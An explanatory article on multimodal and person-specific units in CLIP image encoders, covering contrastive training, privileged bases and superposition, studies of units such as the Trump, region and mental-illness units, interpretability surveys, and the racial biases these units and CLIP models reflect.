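# Multimodal and Person-Specific Neurons in CLIP as Evidence for Concepts in Single Units

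## CLIP, its units and the idea of a privileged basis

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) is a family of neural networks that OpenAI released in 2021. A CLIP model turns an image and a caption into two lists of numbers of the same length, and its training makes the lists similar when the image and the caption belong together. A *unit* is one coordinate of a layer's activations, the numbers that the layer produces for a given input. Most of the literature calls a unit a "neuron", by analogy with the brain. In the same year, researchers at OpenAI reported that some units on the image side each respond to one person, place or idea in photographs, in drawings and in images of the written name. Such a unit is a *multimodal unit*.

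The finding bears on the old question of whether a concept in a biological or artificial neural network has one identifiable location or is a pattern over many units, each involved in many concepts. Judging what a single unit in CLIP could show about this requires knowing how CLIP is trained, which of its numbers people call neurons, and why anyone would expect an individual unit to be special.

### Training on images and captions

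In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) describe a training set of 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. They searched for texts containing one of 500,000 queries and kept up to 20,000 pairs for each. The queries included every word that occurs at least 100 times in English Wikipedia, as well as the titles of Wikipedia articles above a certain search volume. Many of those titles are presumably the names of people and places, so this method made famous names likely to appear often.

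CLIP's developers first trained a network to predict the exact words of each caption. It learned to recognise the classes of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, three times more slowly than a simpler network that predicted which words the caption contains, regardless of order. Replacing prediction with matching made the simpler network another four times more efficient. CLIP therefore learns only to match the *N* images in a batch with their *N* captions.

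Two networks do this together, an image encoder and a text encoder. Each ends in a linear map into a shared space, the *embedding space*, and the model then divides each vector by its length. Write *u*ᵢ for the resulting vector of image *i* and *v*ⱼ for that of caption *j*. Their dot product *u*ᵢ · *v*ⱼ is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they stand at right angles. The loss that training reduces is

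$$L = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{s\,u_i\cdot v_i}}{\sum_{j} e^{s\,u_i\cdot v_j}} + \log\frac{e^{s\,u_i\cdot v_i}}{\sum_{j} e^{s\,u_j\cdot v_i}}\right]$$

The first term is small when image *i* is closer to its own caption than to the other captions in the batch, and the second is small when caption *i* is closer to its own image than to the other images. Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768 pairs, so each image is compared with 32,767 wrong captions. The model learns the scale *s* along with its other parameters. They started it at about 14 (1/0.07) and capped it at 100. At the cap, if one caption's cosine with the image is 0.05 higher than another's, it gets about 148 times the probability.

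CLIP can also classify images without further training, which is what "zero-shot" means here. The user writes a sentence for each possible label, such as "A photo of a dog", the text encoder embeds each sentence, and the model picks the label whose vector has the highest cosine with the image's vector. The best CLIP model Radford and colleagues trained got 76.2% right on ImageNet this way, without using any of the dataset's 1.28 million labelled training photographs. Each label therefore corresponds to a *direction* in the embedding space, meaning a weighted combination of all its coordinates. A single unit is a direction with only one nonzero weight, and the classification step does not favour such directions over others.

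Training on the pairs also gave the models some ability to read, since many images on the internet contain words. When Radford and colleagues rendered the sentences of a sentiment-classification dataset as images, a linear classifier on CLIP's image representation reached 80.5% accuracy, about the same as a simple baseline given the text itself. The ability was uneven, and on handwritten digits zero-shot CLIP did worse than logistic regression on raw pixels.

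### Four things that people call neurons

Radford and colleagues trained image encoders of two designs, which together contain at least four kinds of number that papers call neurons.

Five of the models are ResNets, a type of convolutional network. A convolutional layer applies a set of small filters at every position of the image, and the output of one filter is a *channel*. A ReLU follows the last convolutional layer, keeping positive numbers and replacing negative ones with zero. The mid-sized model RN50x4, where the search for multimodal units was concentrated, has 2,560 channels at this point. An attention-based pooling step then merges all image positions into one vector, and a linear map turns that vector into a 640-coordinate embedding.

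The other three are vision transformers. *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP* (Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt, 2024) describes how such a transformer cuts the image into patches, represents each patch as a vector, and adds one extra vector, the *class token*, from which the model computes the final embedding. Attention layers move information between these vectors. MLP (multilayer perceptron) blocks alternate with the attention layers and process each vector separately, applying a linear map, then GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, and then a second linear map. Both attention layers and MLP blocks add their output to a running total, the *residual stream*. In ViT-L/14, the largest of the three, the residual stream has 1,024 coordinates and the embedding has 768.

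| What "neuron" can mean | Where it sits | Nonlinear function on each coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| Channel | last convolutional layer of a ResNet model | ReLU |
| MLP unit | inside each MLP block of a transformer model | GELU |
| Residual-stream coordinate | running total between transformer layers | none |
| Embedding coordinate | output of either design | none |

The last column matters most. Because the rows differ there, a result about one does not automatically apply to another. For example, Gandelsman and colleagues studied MLP units in transformers, whereas the multimodal units of 2021 were channels in ResNets.

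### Local, sparse and distributed codes

In a layer of 2,560 units, a *local code* gives each concept its own unit, which is active only when that concept is present. Such a code is easy to interpret but can represent at most 2,560 concepts. In a *distributed code*, each concept corresponds to a pattern over many units, and each unit contributes to many concepts. A *sparse code* lies between the two, with only a few units active for any one input, although a unit may still belong to several patterns. Even with very few active units, a sparse code has far more capacity than a local one. If three units together identify a concept, 2,560 units provide about 2.8 billion possible triples. But the code can become ambiguous when several concepts occur at once, because the active units of two patterns may include all the units of a third.

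A unit that responds to several unrelated concepts is *polysemantic*. Gandelsman and colleagues found many such units among CLIP's MLP units. For one unit in the smaller transformer ViT-B/32, the best-fitting descriptions included a stretch limousine, a pinstriped suit and the neck folds of a bullmastiff. Their method makes units look somewhat more polysemantic, because it rewrites each unit's effect as a weighted sum of a preset number of texts (128 in that example) and so returns a long list for any unit. But they checked that the listed concepts track which images activate the unit.

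One explanation for polysemantic units is *superposition*, in which a layer stores more features than it has units by giving the features overlapping directions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed that small networks do this under some conditions. A "feature" is roughly a property of the input that the network represents. Elhage and colleagues say they are not confident in any definition, but they work with the idea that a feature is whatever a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a unit to. They concede that this is slightly circular. It is also a little awkward for the present dispute, because it defines features in terms of single units.

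Their simplest network compresses a list of features *x* into a shorter vector *h* = *Wx* and then computes a reconstruction, *x′* = ReLU(*W*ᵀ*h* + *b*). With five features and two dimensions, the number of features the network stores depends on how often they occur. If they are all present most of the time, it stores the two most important at right angles and drops the rest. If each is absent 80% of the time, it stores four, as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. If each is absent 90% of the time, it stores all five, arranged as a pentagon.

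Neighbouring directions in the pentagon are 72 degrees apart. When one feature is active at strength 1, the recovery step computes 1 for that feature, about 0.31 for its two neighbours and about −0.81 for the two on the far side. The ReLU removes the negative values, and a bias of −0.31 removes the neighbours' values, which leaves the active feature at 0.69 and the other four at zero. This result is tolerable as long as features rarely occur together. If they often do, the unwanted values add up and the scheme fails, which is why superposition appears only when features are sparse.

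Superposition and polysemantic units often occur together, but neither implies the other. A layer with two units can represent two features without superposition, but if both features lie at 45 degrees to the unit axes, each unit responds to both. Features can also overlap in a space where there is no reason to examine individual coordinates, such as the residual stream.

### What makes a basis privileged

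The same activations can be described using many different sets of axes. Two units define two axes, but axes rotated by 30 or 45 degrees would describe the same points just as well. Unless there is some reason to prefer the axes that correspond to single units, asking what a unit means is asking about an arbitrarily chosen direction.

Elhage and colleagues explain the idea of a privileged basis with a thought experiment in which a layer produces activations *h* and the next layer multiplies them by a weight matrix *W*. If we multiply the activations by any invertible matrix *M* and replace *W* with *WM*⁻¹, the next layer receives *WM*⁻¹*Mh* = *Wh*, as before. The network still computes the same function, but each coordinate of the activations is now a mixture of the old ones. When this change is possible, the original coordinates have no special role. A nonlinear function that acts on each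 coordinate separately, such as ReLU, prevents it. A *privileged basis* is a set of axes that the network's computation treats differently from rotated axes.

Two units are enough to see it. Let concept A correspond to the activations (1, 0) and concept B to (0, 1). Turning both by 45 degrees gives

- A: (1, 0) → (0.71, 0.71)
- B: (0, 1) → (−0.71, 0.71)

All the information is still there. Both vectors still have length 1, they are still at right angles, and the distance between them is still 1.41. A later layer that detected A with the weights (1, 0) can use (0.71, 0.71) instead and produce the same outputs.

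Applying a ReLU to each coordinate leaves the unrotated points, (1, 0) and (0, 1), unchanged because they contain no negative numbers. The rotated A is also unchanged, but the rotated B becomes (0, 0.71). This shortens B, halves the distance between the two rotated points to 0.71, and reduces the angle between them to 45 degrees.

The next layer could undo this change for these two points alone, since some matrix maps (0.71, 0.71) and (0, 0.71) back to the original points, but it cannot do so for all mixtures. Consider an image with A at strength 1 and B at strength 2, and another with B alone at strength 3. Before the rotation these are (1, 2) and (0, 3), and the ReLU leaves them distinct. After the rotation they are (−0.71, 2.12) and (−2.12, 2.12), and the ReLU turns both into (0, 2.12), so no later weights can separate the two images. Whenever B is at least as strong as A, the ReLU preserves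 only their sum.

Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, worked out which linear changes made before an activation function can be undone by a later layer. For a function σ acting on each coordinate, these are the invertible matrices *A* for which some invertible matrix *B* satisfies σ(*Az*) = *B*σ(*z*) for every *z*. With no nonlinearity, every invertible matrix qualifies. With ReLU, the only ones that qualify reorder the units and multiply each by a positive number, so the set of axes stays the same. The sigmoid, an older S-shaped function, allows only reordering. GELU also rules out rescaling, because GELU(2*z*) is not a fixed multiple of GELU(*z*).

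By this test, the channels and MLP units in CLIP have a privileged basis, and the other two rows of the table, the embedding and the residual stream, do not. The embedding is the clearest case, because applying the same rotation to every image and caption vector leaves all the cosines unchanged, so the loss *L* does not depend on the embedding's choice of coordinates. Elhage and colleagues class the residual stream as non-privileged on similar grounds. That classification deserves some caution, because the argument considers the function a network computes but not how training arrived at it. Radford and colleagues trained CLIP with Adam, an optimiser that adjusts the step size for each weight separately and therefore depends on the choice of axes.

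In the ResNet models, the activations studied come just after a ReLU. They then pass through attention pooling and a linear map, neither of which applies a nonlinear function to single channels. These later steps can use a direction that combines several channels as easily as a single channel, so any incentive to align concepts with single channels comes from the ReLU.

### Three claims that often run together

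"Units are special" can mean at least three things, and evidence for the weakest of them regularly turns up in support of the strongest.

The weakest claim is that the basis is privileged. This is a fact about the architecture, so apart from the caveat about training, one can settle it for each row of the table by looking at which functions come before and after.

A further claim is that features align with the basis, so that the directions the network uses for its concepts run along the axes of single units. This has to be checked in the trained network. Elhage and colleagues state that a privileged basis encourages alignment but does not guarantee it, and *The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025) likewise allows that activations may cluster along the privileged axes, avoid them or show no relation to them.

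*Contravariance Theory* (Yamins and Nayebi, 2026) offers some theoretical support for expecting more than an incentive. It considers two networks whose activations are linear transformations of each other (plus a constant shift) both before and after a nonlinear layer. If the second network's axes were slanted relative to the first's, the nonlinearity would distort the two sets of activations differently, as the ReLU did to the rotated points above, and they would no longer be related in this way after the layer. So the units must match one to one, up to scale in the case of ReLU, wherever the task makes real use of the nonlinearity. The share of units that match is at least the number of nonlinear units the task requires divided by the number in the layer. For example, a task that required 2,000 units in a layer of 2,560 would force at least 78% of them to match.

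The exact theorem needs perfect linear agreement, which real networks never have, although Yamins and Nayebi also give an approximate version. Two networks could also match on every unit without any of those units corresponding to something a person could name. Experiments on whether separately trained networks converge on the same units have had mixed results. *Soft Matching Distance* (2023) reports that the networks match better than they do after a rotation, while *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (2023) reports that trained networks mostly match less well than untrained ones. The two papers use different baselines, so both results may well be right.

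The strongest claim is that each unit carries one concept. Features can align with units in a looser sense even when this claim is false, as another of Elhage and colleagues' toy networks shows. It has ten features of decreasing importance and five hidden units, this time with a ReLU on the hidden layer, which gives it a privileged basis. When each feature is present at least half the time, the network gives each of the five units a single feature. When features are present between 20% and 50% of the time, the three most important have their own units and the next three share the remaining two. Around 5% to 8%, all five units are polysemantic. At 4% and below, each feature corresponds to a pair of units. Five units make ten pairs, so if no two features use the same pair, each unit helps represent four features. In this last case the features still follow the axes in a recognisable way, but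 no unit represents a feature on its own.

These are the best of 1,000 training runs on an artificial task, and Elhage and colleagues say it is unclear how much carries over to real models. Still, in the middle range, a single layer has clean units for the few most important features and shared units for the rest, and the same may be true of CLIP.

The dispute over CLIP is about the second and third claims, since the first is hard to deny for the channels of RN50x4. On one view, multimodal units show that training aligns concepts with single units and that many of these units carry one concept each. Single units would then be a natural place to start when explaining the model. On the opposing view, such units exist but are exceptions in a distributed code, where most concepts are patterns over many units and a direction that mixes units may be just as meaningful as the direction of a single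 unit.

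## What single CLIP units respond to

Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) started the dispute with *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*. They examined the last convolutional layer of four CLIP models, chiefly RN50x4. They studied only the image encoder, so the reported responses to text are to text in the image, for example on a placard or as a single word on a white background.

### How to find out what a unit responds to

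The simplest way to find out what a unit responds to is to run many images through the model and look at the ones that activate the unit most. Gabriel Goh and Michael Petrov came across the Spider-Man unit this way. But the top images may have several things in common. If they all show a politician at a lectern, the unit might respond to the politician, to lecterns or to speeches.

Feature visualization can help to separate these possibilities. It starts from random noise and repeatedly changes the pixels to raise the unit's activation, so that ideally the final image contains only what drives the unit. However, *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) pointed out that optimisation generally produces one extreme example, while a search through real images can turn up varied ones. This is a serious limitation for a unit that responds to a face, a logo and a written name,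 because the optimised image tends to show one of these or an unreadable mixture.

Goh and colleagues therefore developed a version that steers the image towards a chosen theme, or *facet*, such as faces or text. Let *g* turn an image *x* into the activations of an earlier layer, and let *f* turn those activations into the activation of the unit under study. Ordinary feature visualization maximises *f*(*g*(*x*)). The faceted version maximises

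$$f(g(x)) + w^{\top}\big(g(x)\odot\nabla f(g(x))\big)$$

Here *w* contains the weights of a linear classifier trained on the earlier layer to distinguish images of the theme from generic natural images. The gradient ∇*f* measures how much a small increase in each earlier activation would raise the unit's activation, and ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. Suppose one coordinate of the earlier layer responds to eyes, has an activation of 2, and has a weight of 1 in the face classifier. If its gradient is 0.5, it adds 1 to the second term. If its gradient is 0, it adds nothing, even when the image looks more like a face. A simpler second term, *w*ᵀ*g*(*x*), would increase for any face, whether or not its features affect the unit, and it gave much worse images.

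Both kinds of picture need independent support. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, altered a network so that its feature visualizations showed arbitrary pictures, such as the Mona Lisa, while its ImageNet accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. Nobody has altered CLIP in this way, but Geirhos and colleagues also found that ordinary networks process feature visualizations along largely different paths from natural images, which makes the visualizations doubtful evidence of how a network handles photographs. Faceted images need a little more caution. Because they are optimized to show a face, the appearance of a face is weak evidence that the unit responds to faces, and the identity of the face is more informative.

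For text, Goh and colleagues rendered English words as images and recorded which ones activated each unit most.

All these methods focus on a unit's strongest responses. To study the rest of the range, the researchers divided it into equal intervals, from the most negative activation to the most positive, and sampled a fixed number of images for each. The images came from held-out data with the same distribution as CLIP's training data. The researchers had to check millions of images to fill the extreme intervals. Nick Cammarata, one of the researchers, sorted the sampled images into categories without seeing how strongly each had activated the unit. He labelled more than 1,500 images for three units.

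This procedure estimates what share of the images at a given activation belongs to each category, so it measures precision and gives little information about recall. The plots also give rare, extreme activations as much space as the weak ones that make up most of the data. Cammarata did not see the activations, but the team's hypothesis about each unit influenced the categories he used.

### Spider-Man and Donald Trump

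Unit 244 in RN50x4 responds to photographs of people in Spider-Man costumes, to comics and drawings of the character, and to images of the word "spider". Goh and colleagues compare it with a neuron in the human brain that responds to photographs and drawings of the actress Halle Berry and to her written name. They contrast unit 244 with unit 483 of Inception v1, an older network trained to classify photographs. Unit 483 responds to photographed faces in general, but not significantly to drawn faces or to text.

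Unit 244 also responds to real spiders, to spider-themed icons, and to other heroes and villains from the Spider-Man comics and films. Presumably the word "spider" in captions helped to produce this mix of responses. The response to spiders makes it harder to call this a *person unit*, which is supposed to be one that responds most strongly to a single individual or character. Cammarata labelled images across the whole range of responses for three units, but not for this one, so it is not clear how its response to Spider-Man compares with its response to an ordinary spider.

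The evidence is much better for the Donald Trump unit. Trump is the only person for whom Goh and colleagues found a unit in every CLIP model they examined. Cammarata labelled about 650 images for it, and more than 90% of those with activations above 30 standard deviations were related to Trump. (A bell curve would almost never produce a value that far from zero, but the activations have much thicker tails.) The unit responds strongly to him in many settings, including caricatures and an effigy. However, "related to Trump" includes more than pictures of him, and the unit also responds to political symbols such as "Make America Great Again" hats.

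To see how the unit responds to other people, the team searched Google Images for eleven public figures "giving a speech at a microphone". They removed photographs that did not show the person's face clearly and took the median activation for each person. Without a similar setting, a politician might have scored highly just for standing among flags. Trump's vice-president, Mike Pence, and his former adviser, Steve Bannon, both activated the unit, though less than Trump did. Goh and colleagues compare such a unit to a landscape of associations in which the person is the tallest peak.

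Images of the musicians Nicki Minaj and Eminem, the video game Fortnite, Martin Luther King Jr. and rainbow flags all gave negative activations. Only four of the labelled images concerned black or gay rights, so the team searched for "black rights" and "gay rights" and took the first ten images for each without looking at their activations. These images reliably gave values between about −3 and −6 standard deviations. Specific symbols, such as rainbow flags and photographs of King, were consistently at −4 or below, while a picture of teenagers with raised fists was at −2.5. The sample was only twenty images, but the effect was consistently negative.

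The role of these negative responses in the model is less clear. The ReLU sets them to zero, so later layers receive the same value from this unit for a rainbow flag as for anything else that leaves it inactive. The unit's output therefore cannot represent "the opposite of Trump", although its negative values before the ReLU do show which images the earlier layers push away from its topic.

Other person units have similarly wide associations. One responds to paintings of Jesus, his written name, crosses and crowns of thorns, and its feature visualization shows him as a baby in the arms of the Virgin Mary. A Hitler unit responds to his face, Nazi symbols, historical documents and German food, a looser association. Most people the models can recognise have no unit of their own.

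### Units for parts of the world

A *region unit* responds most strongly to a geographic area. These units respond to an even wider mix of things than person units do: the names of countries and cities, architecture, clothing, wildlife, public figures, and the faces of the area's most common ethnic group. Many also respond to the right part of a world map, even one without labels. Their map responses are strongest near distinctive coastlines, such as the Gulf of Carpentaria for Australia.

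Goh and colleagues found that Arabic, Chinese or Japanese writing activates the corresponding region units, but they found no case in which the model connected a word in a non-Latin script with its meaning. A region unit's response to writing may therefore depend on what a word means, as with the name of a city, or only on what the letters look like.

The areas range in size from the Northern Hemisphere to the West Coast of the United States. The Northern Hemisphere unit responds to moose, bears, coniferous forest and the top third of a world map. Units for larger areas do not always respond to smaller areas within them. The Europe unit responds to the names of European cities, but the general United States unit mostly stays inactive when a more specific unit, such as the West Coast unit, responds.

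To estimate the number of region units, Goh and colleagues took the five rendered words that activated each unit most and checked them against a list of place names, related adjectives and names for inhabitants, and currencies. In RN50x4, 64 units (2.5%) had all five words on the list. In other CLIP models, the share ranged from 2% to 4%. This test misses units whose words are only indirectly geographic, such as "hockey" for Canada or "volkswagen" for Germany. They therefore grouped the units by how many of their five words were geographic and estimated the share of region units in each group. This gave a total of about 4%, or roughly 100 units, though a looser definition could raise it to 8%.

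The definition matters because many units respond to places without being mainly about them. A unit for entrepreneurship responds weakly to California on a map, and one for cold responds to the Arctic. An angel unit also responds to California, presumably because of Los Angeles. Checking whether a unit responds to the same area on several maps, and to the names of places there, guards against quirks of a particular map.

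RN50x4 has three units for parts of Africa, and Cammarata labelled more than 400 images for one of them. Goh and colleagues call it the East Africa unit, but they write that the unit in the plot responds most strongly to the word "Ghana", the name of a West African country. They say they know less about Africa than the units seem to encode, so the label may be wrong.

The unit's strongest activations come from flags, country names, maps, and the logos of television networks and mobile-phone companies. Its medium activations mostly concern ethnicity and come from images of people of African descent. Goh and colleagues suggest that the unit responds more strongly to flags because they are better evidence of where a photograph comes from, even though they seldom appear. They suggest that faces produce weaker activations because they are weak evidence of location, although every photograph of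 people contains one.

On this account, the unit still represents one thing: how strongly an image suggests a certain part of Africa. The explanation is plausible, but medium activations are much more common than strong ones, so for most of the images that activate it, the unit works more like a detector of black people than of a region. Someone who had seen only the top images would have no reason to suspect this.

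Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, measured how much these weaker activations can matter in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, rather than in CLIP. They set one unit at a time to zero and recorded how the network's accuracy and loss changed on each validation image. In the last block, the 100 images that activated a unit most accounted on average for only 2% of its total effect, and the top 10% of images accounted for 39%. One unit in that block responded to snow and skiing at high activations and to dog-like animals at lower ones. This is harder to explain as strong and weak evidence for the same thing, although sled dogs are a possible link.

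### A unit for mental illness

The third unit that Cammarata labelled concerns an idea, and Goh and colleagues call it the mental illness unit. Images of words such as "depression", "anxiety", "therapy" and "psycho" activate it strongly, while pictures of drugs and of sad or stressed faces activate it more weakly. In the lower and middle part of its range, it also responds to ordinary negative emotions such as sadness. Its most negative activations, before the ReLU, come from exercise, sport and music events. Pictures of pets and holidays also tend to give negative values.

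This unit is multimodal in a looser sense than the Trump unit. A photograph of Trump and his written name refer to the same man, but a sad face and the word "disorder" share only a subject that people write about. The unit also groups things that a careful observer would keep apart, since sadness is not an illness and a drug may be a treatment or a cause. It is one of dozens of units for emotions and mental states. Another, for surprise, responds to faces, even when a hand or an object covers most of the face, and to slang such as "OMG!".

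Some units for simple ideas are multimodal too. One responds to the colour yellow and to images of the words "yellow", "banana" and "lemon".

### How many units are interpretable

Well-chosen examples could make any layer look interpretable, so the share of units with a recognisable meaning matters. Goh and colleagues checked a sample of 50 units from the last convolutional layer and judged 38 of them (76%, with a 95% confidence interval of 64% to 88%) to be interpretable. Another nine (18%) were polysemantic but responded only to recognisable concepts. They could not yet interpret the remaining three (6%).

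The interval accounts for chance in which units were sampled. If the same judges had gone through all 2,560 units in RN50x4 by the same standard, they would probably have accepted between 1,640 and 2,250. If one accepts their judgements, units with a recognisable meaning are not rare in this layer. The sample is much less informative about the smaller categories. The interval for polysemantic units, calculated in the same way, runs from about 7% to 29%.

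The researchers who developed the idea of multimodal units also decided which units counted as interpretable. They reported no measure of agreement between judges, so we don't know how far other people would have agreed. The survey used feature visualizations, the most activating images and the most activating words, which all show what activates a unit most strongly. Labelling across the whole range of activation, which revealed the change in the East Africa unit, covered only three units. "Interpretable" is also a broader description than "multimodal" or "responsive to one concept", because it would include a unit for a texture or a loose topic.

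Some polysemantic units respond to oddly related concepts. One responds to Philadelphia, the Philippines and the name Philip, and another to actors and velociraptors. Goh and colleagues call a unit "conjoined" when its concepts overlap superficially in one facet, here spelling, and it also responds to each concept in other forms. They suggest that such pairs may be left over from early in training, when the model could not yet tell the words apart, but say they may also be coincidences, since any two concepts have many facets in which they might overlap.

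In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) asked crowd workers to predict the responses of 84 randomly chosen units in each of nine networks, including a CLIP ResNet-50. Workers saw nine images that activated a unit strongly and nine that activated it weakly, then chose which of two new images would activate it more. When the examples were natural images and the new images came from the two extremes of the unit's activation range, workers were right about 80% of the time for every network, compared with 50% for guessing. Feature visualizations helped less than natural images in every network.

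Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the test for the CLIP ResNet-50 and an ordinary ResNet-50 with slightly less extreme images, taking the more activating image from the 99th percentile of the unit's range instead of the very top. Scores fell steeply with natural images and almost to chance with feature visualizations, so what people learned from the top images was a poor guide to the other 99%. Units that were easy to understand at the extremes did not necessarily stay easy to understand.

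This does not contradict the census, because the two studies differ in ways that would make the census figure higher. Zimmermann and colleagues drew units from many layers, and in the CLIP models the later layers were clearly easier to interpret than the early ones. Their images came from ImageNet, which has few pictures of politicians or written names, so the test could reveal little of the range of things a multimodal unit responds to. The workers also spent far less time on each unit than a researcher would. Still, only the Zimmermann study gave people a test they could fail, and it suggests that the 76% would be lower if "interpretable" meant that people could predict how a unit responds to moderately activating images.

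### What a label means

Goh and colleagues were careful about what to call these units. A "grandmother neuron" is a hypothetical brain cell that responds very specifically to one complex thing, such as a person's grandmother. The CLIP units do not fit this definition, because the Obama unit also responds to Michelle Obama, and a unit for morning responds to pictures of breakfast. They also worried that the term "concept neuron", which some neuroscientists use for real cells, would lead people to read too much into artificial units. They preferred to think of a unit as a visual version of a *topic feature*, which is active for things that a word embedding would place close together. A word embedding represents words as vectors, with similar vectors for words that occur in similar contexts.

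If the Trump unit represents a topic, its response to Pence is not a mistake. This description is more accurate but harder to refute, since almost anything with some connection to Trump can count as part of the topic. If it is right, the unit should respond less to people who are less closely associated with Trump. The comparison of public figures is valuable because it could have shown otherwise.

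Words that produce similar activations in CLIP don't always have similar meanings. Goh and colleagues compared the model's activations for images of different words and found that the closest words to "Jesus" included "Christ", "God" and "Bible". The closest words to "France" included "French" and "Paris", but also "Francis" and the French articles "Les" and "Des". An ordinary word embedding instead placed "France" near other countries, such as Austria and Belgium.

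A label can also summarize a unit reasonably well but miss that the model uses the unit in more than one way. Bu and Gandelsman (2025), in *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition*, studied how the attention pooling after the last convolutional layer processes a unit's activation. The pooling has several attention heads, and each one adds its own version of the unit's contribution to the final embedding. In RN50x16, a larger relative of RN50x4, the images for which unit 624 contributes most show butterflies, while the images for which it contributes most through head 21 show butterflies on clothing. When Bu and Gandelsman replaced each unit's varying contribution with a single direction in the embedding, ImageNet accuracy fell from 70.7% to 66.9%. Accuracy did not fall when they used a separate direction for each pair of a unit and a head.

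Their results also show how much a label depends on the method that produces it. The top images for unit 2384 show routers. But when Bu and Gandelsman described the unit's main direction as a weighted combination of English words, the leading words were "kobe", "alfa" (with a negative weight) and "redmond". The word "routers" came first only for the unit's contribution through one head.

The choice of label matters more when a unit's associations concern groups of people. In its announcement of the study, OpenAI mentioned a "Middle East" unit (number 1895) associated with terrorism, an "immigration" unit (395) that responds to Latin America, and a unit (1257) that responds to both dark-skinned people and gorillas. Goh and colleagues describe a terrorism unit that responds to the Middle East on a map, and a "terrorism/Islam" unit that responds to images of the words "Terrorism", "Attack" and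 "Horror" as well as "Islam", "Allah" and "Muslim".

These descriptions may all refer to one unit, which would then have been described as a region with an unfortunate association, a crime with a geographic side, and a mixture of a crime and a religion. The activations don't determine which description is right. Labels like these name only the most prominent part of what a unit responds to. A unit labeled "Middle East" could also activate for a picture of an attack somewhere else, and a picture of a mosque may add to the score of a caption about terrorism, because the unit does not separate the region from terrorism. A person who reads the label will assume that the unit measures only whether an image has to do with the region, since terrorism is not part of the ordinary meaning of "Middle East".

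The association also appears in the combined activations of many units. Goh and colleagues compared the whole pattern of activations for an image of the word "Terrorist" with the patterns for other words, after subtracting the average over 10,000 words to remove what all images of black text on white have in common. The closest word that did not contain "terror" was "Muslims", with a cosine similarity of 0.52. They add that a unit for a sensitive topic does not by itself make a model prejudiced. For example, a unit that responds to hate speech might help the model match a hateful image with a caption that refutes it.

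Hamidieh, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Implicit Social Biases in Vision-Language Models*, found the same association in CLIP models with transformer image encoders, using photographs that show only faces. They measured, in standard deviations, how much closer a caption is to one group's faces than to all the others. In a model trained on LAION-2B, a public collection of two billion image-text pairs, "terrorist" scored 1.05 for Middle Eastern faces. For the white, black, Latino and East Asian groups, the highest-scoring word in the same crime category scored between 0.2 and 0.4. OpenAI's ViT-B/32 also linked "terrorist" most strongly with Middle Eastern men. The link was stronger in a version of CLIP that other researchers had adjusted to reduce gender bias.

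The likely source is the captions. OpenAI has not released CLIP's training data, but Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) examined a public dataset of similar size in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*. They used classifiers to label the perceived ethnicity of nearly 200 million pictured people, then selected the images whose captions contained any of 63 words related to crime. People labelled as Middle Eastern made up about three times as large a share of these images as of the whole dataset. The share of people labelled as black was 51% higher, and the share labelled as white was 22% lower. The labels are uncertain, since two human annotators agreed only moderately about ethnicity, but labelling errors alone are unlikely to explain differences this large.

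For gender, it is easier to measure how directly such patterns pass into a model. Girrbach and colleagues counted how often words for social roles and occupations appeared with pictures of women or men, and compared these counts with the gender associations of a CLIP model trained on the same data. A linear fit explained between 57% and 71% of the variation, depending on which images they used to test the model. Their results for ethnicity were inconclusive because too few images of non-white people came with the words they tested.

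## The case that single units carry concepts

A defensible version of the case for single units holds that training gives some common or important concepts their own units, and that the model represents many other concepts as short sums of these units. If this is right, someone who knew what the units meant could also read the sums. Gabriel Goh told Fortune (2021) that the discovery of multimodal neurons in CLIP was perhaps evidence that neural networks are "not as incomprehensible as we might think".

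The argument has four premises:

- Some units respond to one concept in photographs, drawings and written words.
- The model's outputs depend on these units in a way that fits the concept.
- Separately trained models develop similar units.
- Chance would almost never produce such units if concepts had no tendency to align with them.

The Trump unit's responses support the first premise well, at least for that unit. But they don't show that the model uses the unit, since its activation might have no effect on later layers.

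### What a unit adds to the score

In the ResNet models, only attention pooling and a linear map separate the last convolutional layer from the embedding. This makes it possible to estimate what each unit adds to the match between an image and a caption. Let *x*ₚ be the activations of all the units at image position *p*. The pooling layer computes a weight *A*ₚ for each position, with all the weights adding up to 1, and the embedding is

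$$y = W_o W_v \sum_p A_p\, x_p$$

where *W*ᵥ and *W*ₒ are learned matrices. The only nonlinear step is the calculation of the weights *A*ₚ, which depend on the activations. If the activations were the same at every position, the weights would make no difference, because any weighted average of identical vectors is that same vector. The embedding would then be a linear function of the activations, apart from a constant. Goh and colleagues adopt this simplification, concentrate on the score before the division by the vectors' lengths, and write it as

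$$x_{\text{img}}^{\top} W x_{\text{text}} = \sum_i x_i\,(W x_{\text{text}})_i$$

Here *x*ᵢ is the activation of unit *i*, *x*ₜₑₓₜ is the embedding of the caption, and *W* is a fixed matrix. The score is *bilinear*, meaning it is linear in the image's activations for a fixed caption and linear in the caption's embedding for a fixed image. Each caption therefore gives each unit a weight, and the unit adds its activation times that weight to the score. If a caption about a dog gives a weight of 0.5 to a unit whose activation is 4, the unit adds 2.

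Goh and colleagues admit that the approximation is somewhat extreme, since real images differ from place to place. If it were exact, each unit would push the embedding along the same direction for every image. Bu and Gandelsman later imposed this condition in their single-direction test, and the results suggest that the approximation is still fairly good. ImageNet accuracy fell by only a few points in RN50x16, and from 73.9% to 71.0% in the larger RN50x64.

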